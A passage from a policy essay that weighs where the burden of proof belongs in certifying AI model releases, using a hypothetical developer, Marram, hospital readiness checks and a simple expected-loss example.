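Marram couldn't publish until the certifier was satisfied that society was ready. Under the Illinois and California laws, a developer can publish whenever it likes, and outsiders have to show that its model is dangerous. Critics of evaluation regimes object that this puts the burden of proof on the wrong side, because the company knows most about its model and profits from releasing it, while outsiders have less money and less access. If the outsiders find nothing, the company can call the model independently tested, even if the evaluator had only a week to test it.

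The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could "do more to protect AI companies than people". Under the abandoned draft of SB 813, for example, someone injured by a certified model would have had to overcome a presumption that its developer had been careful, so a lenient certifier would have made it harder for victims to win in court.

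Where the burden of proof lies matters most when the evidence is poor, as it usually is for readiness. In the earlier example, a release is worth 1 if society is ready and −9 if it isn't, so at even odds the average loss is 4. The public bears that loss if the rule allows release unless an evaluator is 90% sure that society isn't ready. Requiring 90% confidence that society is ready would instead keep the weights private, and the public would bear only any loss from the delay.

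The objection is persuasive for the part of the judgement that concerns the model. A developer can reasonably be expected to hand over its model, complete test records and enough time, as a drug company does with its trials, and to delay release if it doesn't. The objection is less persuasive for the part that concerns society. Marram has no right to inspect hospitals and can't make them install updates. A law that required it to prove that hospitals were ready would come close to banning open weights, which would benefit its closed competitors. In the example, public money and the levy paid for the hospital checks, while any remaining doubt counted against release.

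Counting doubt against release still seems unfair to a developer if hospitals never reach 85%. It would be better to make the certifier remeasure the defences every six months and publish the result than to let refusals lapse after a year, which would put the burden back on the public just because time had passed. A refusal would then last only as long as the certifier had recent evidence for it, and the hospitals would know how far they were from 85%.
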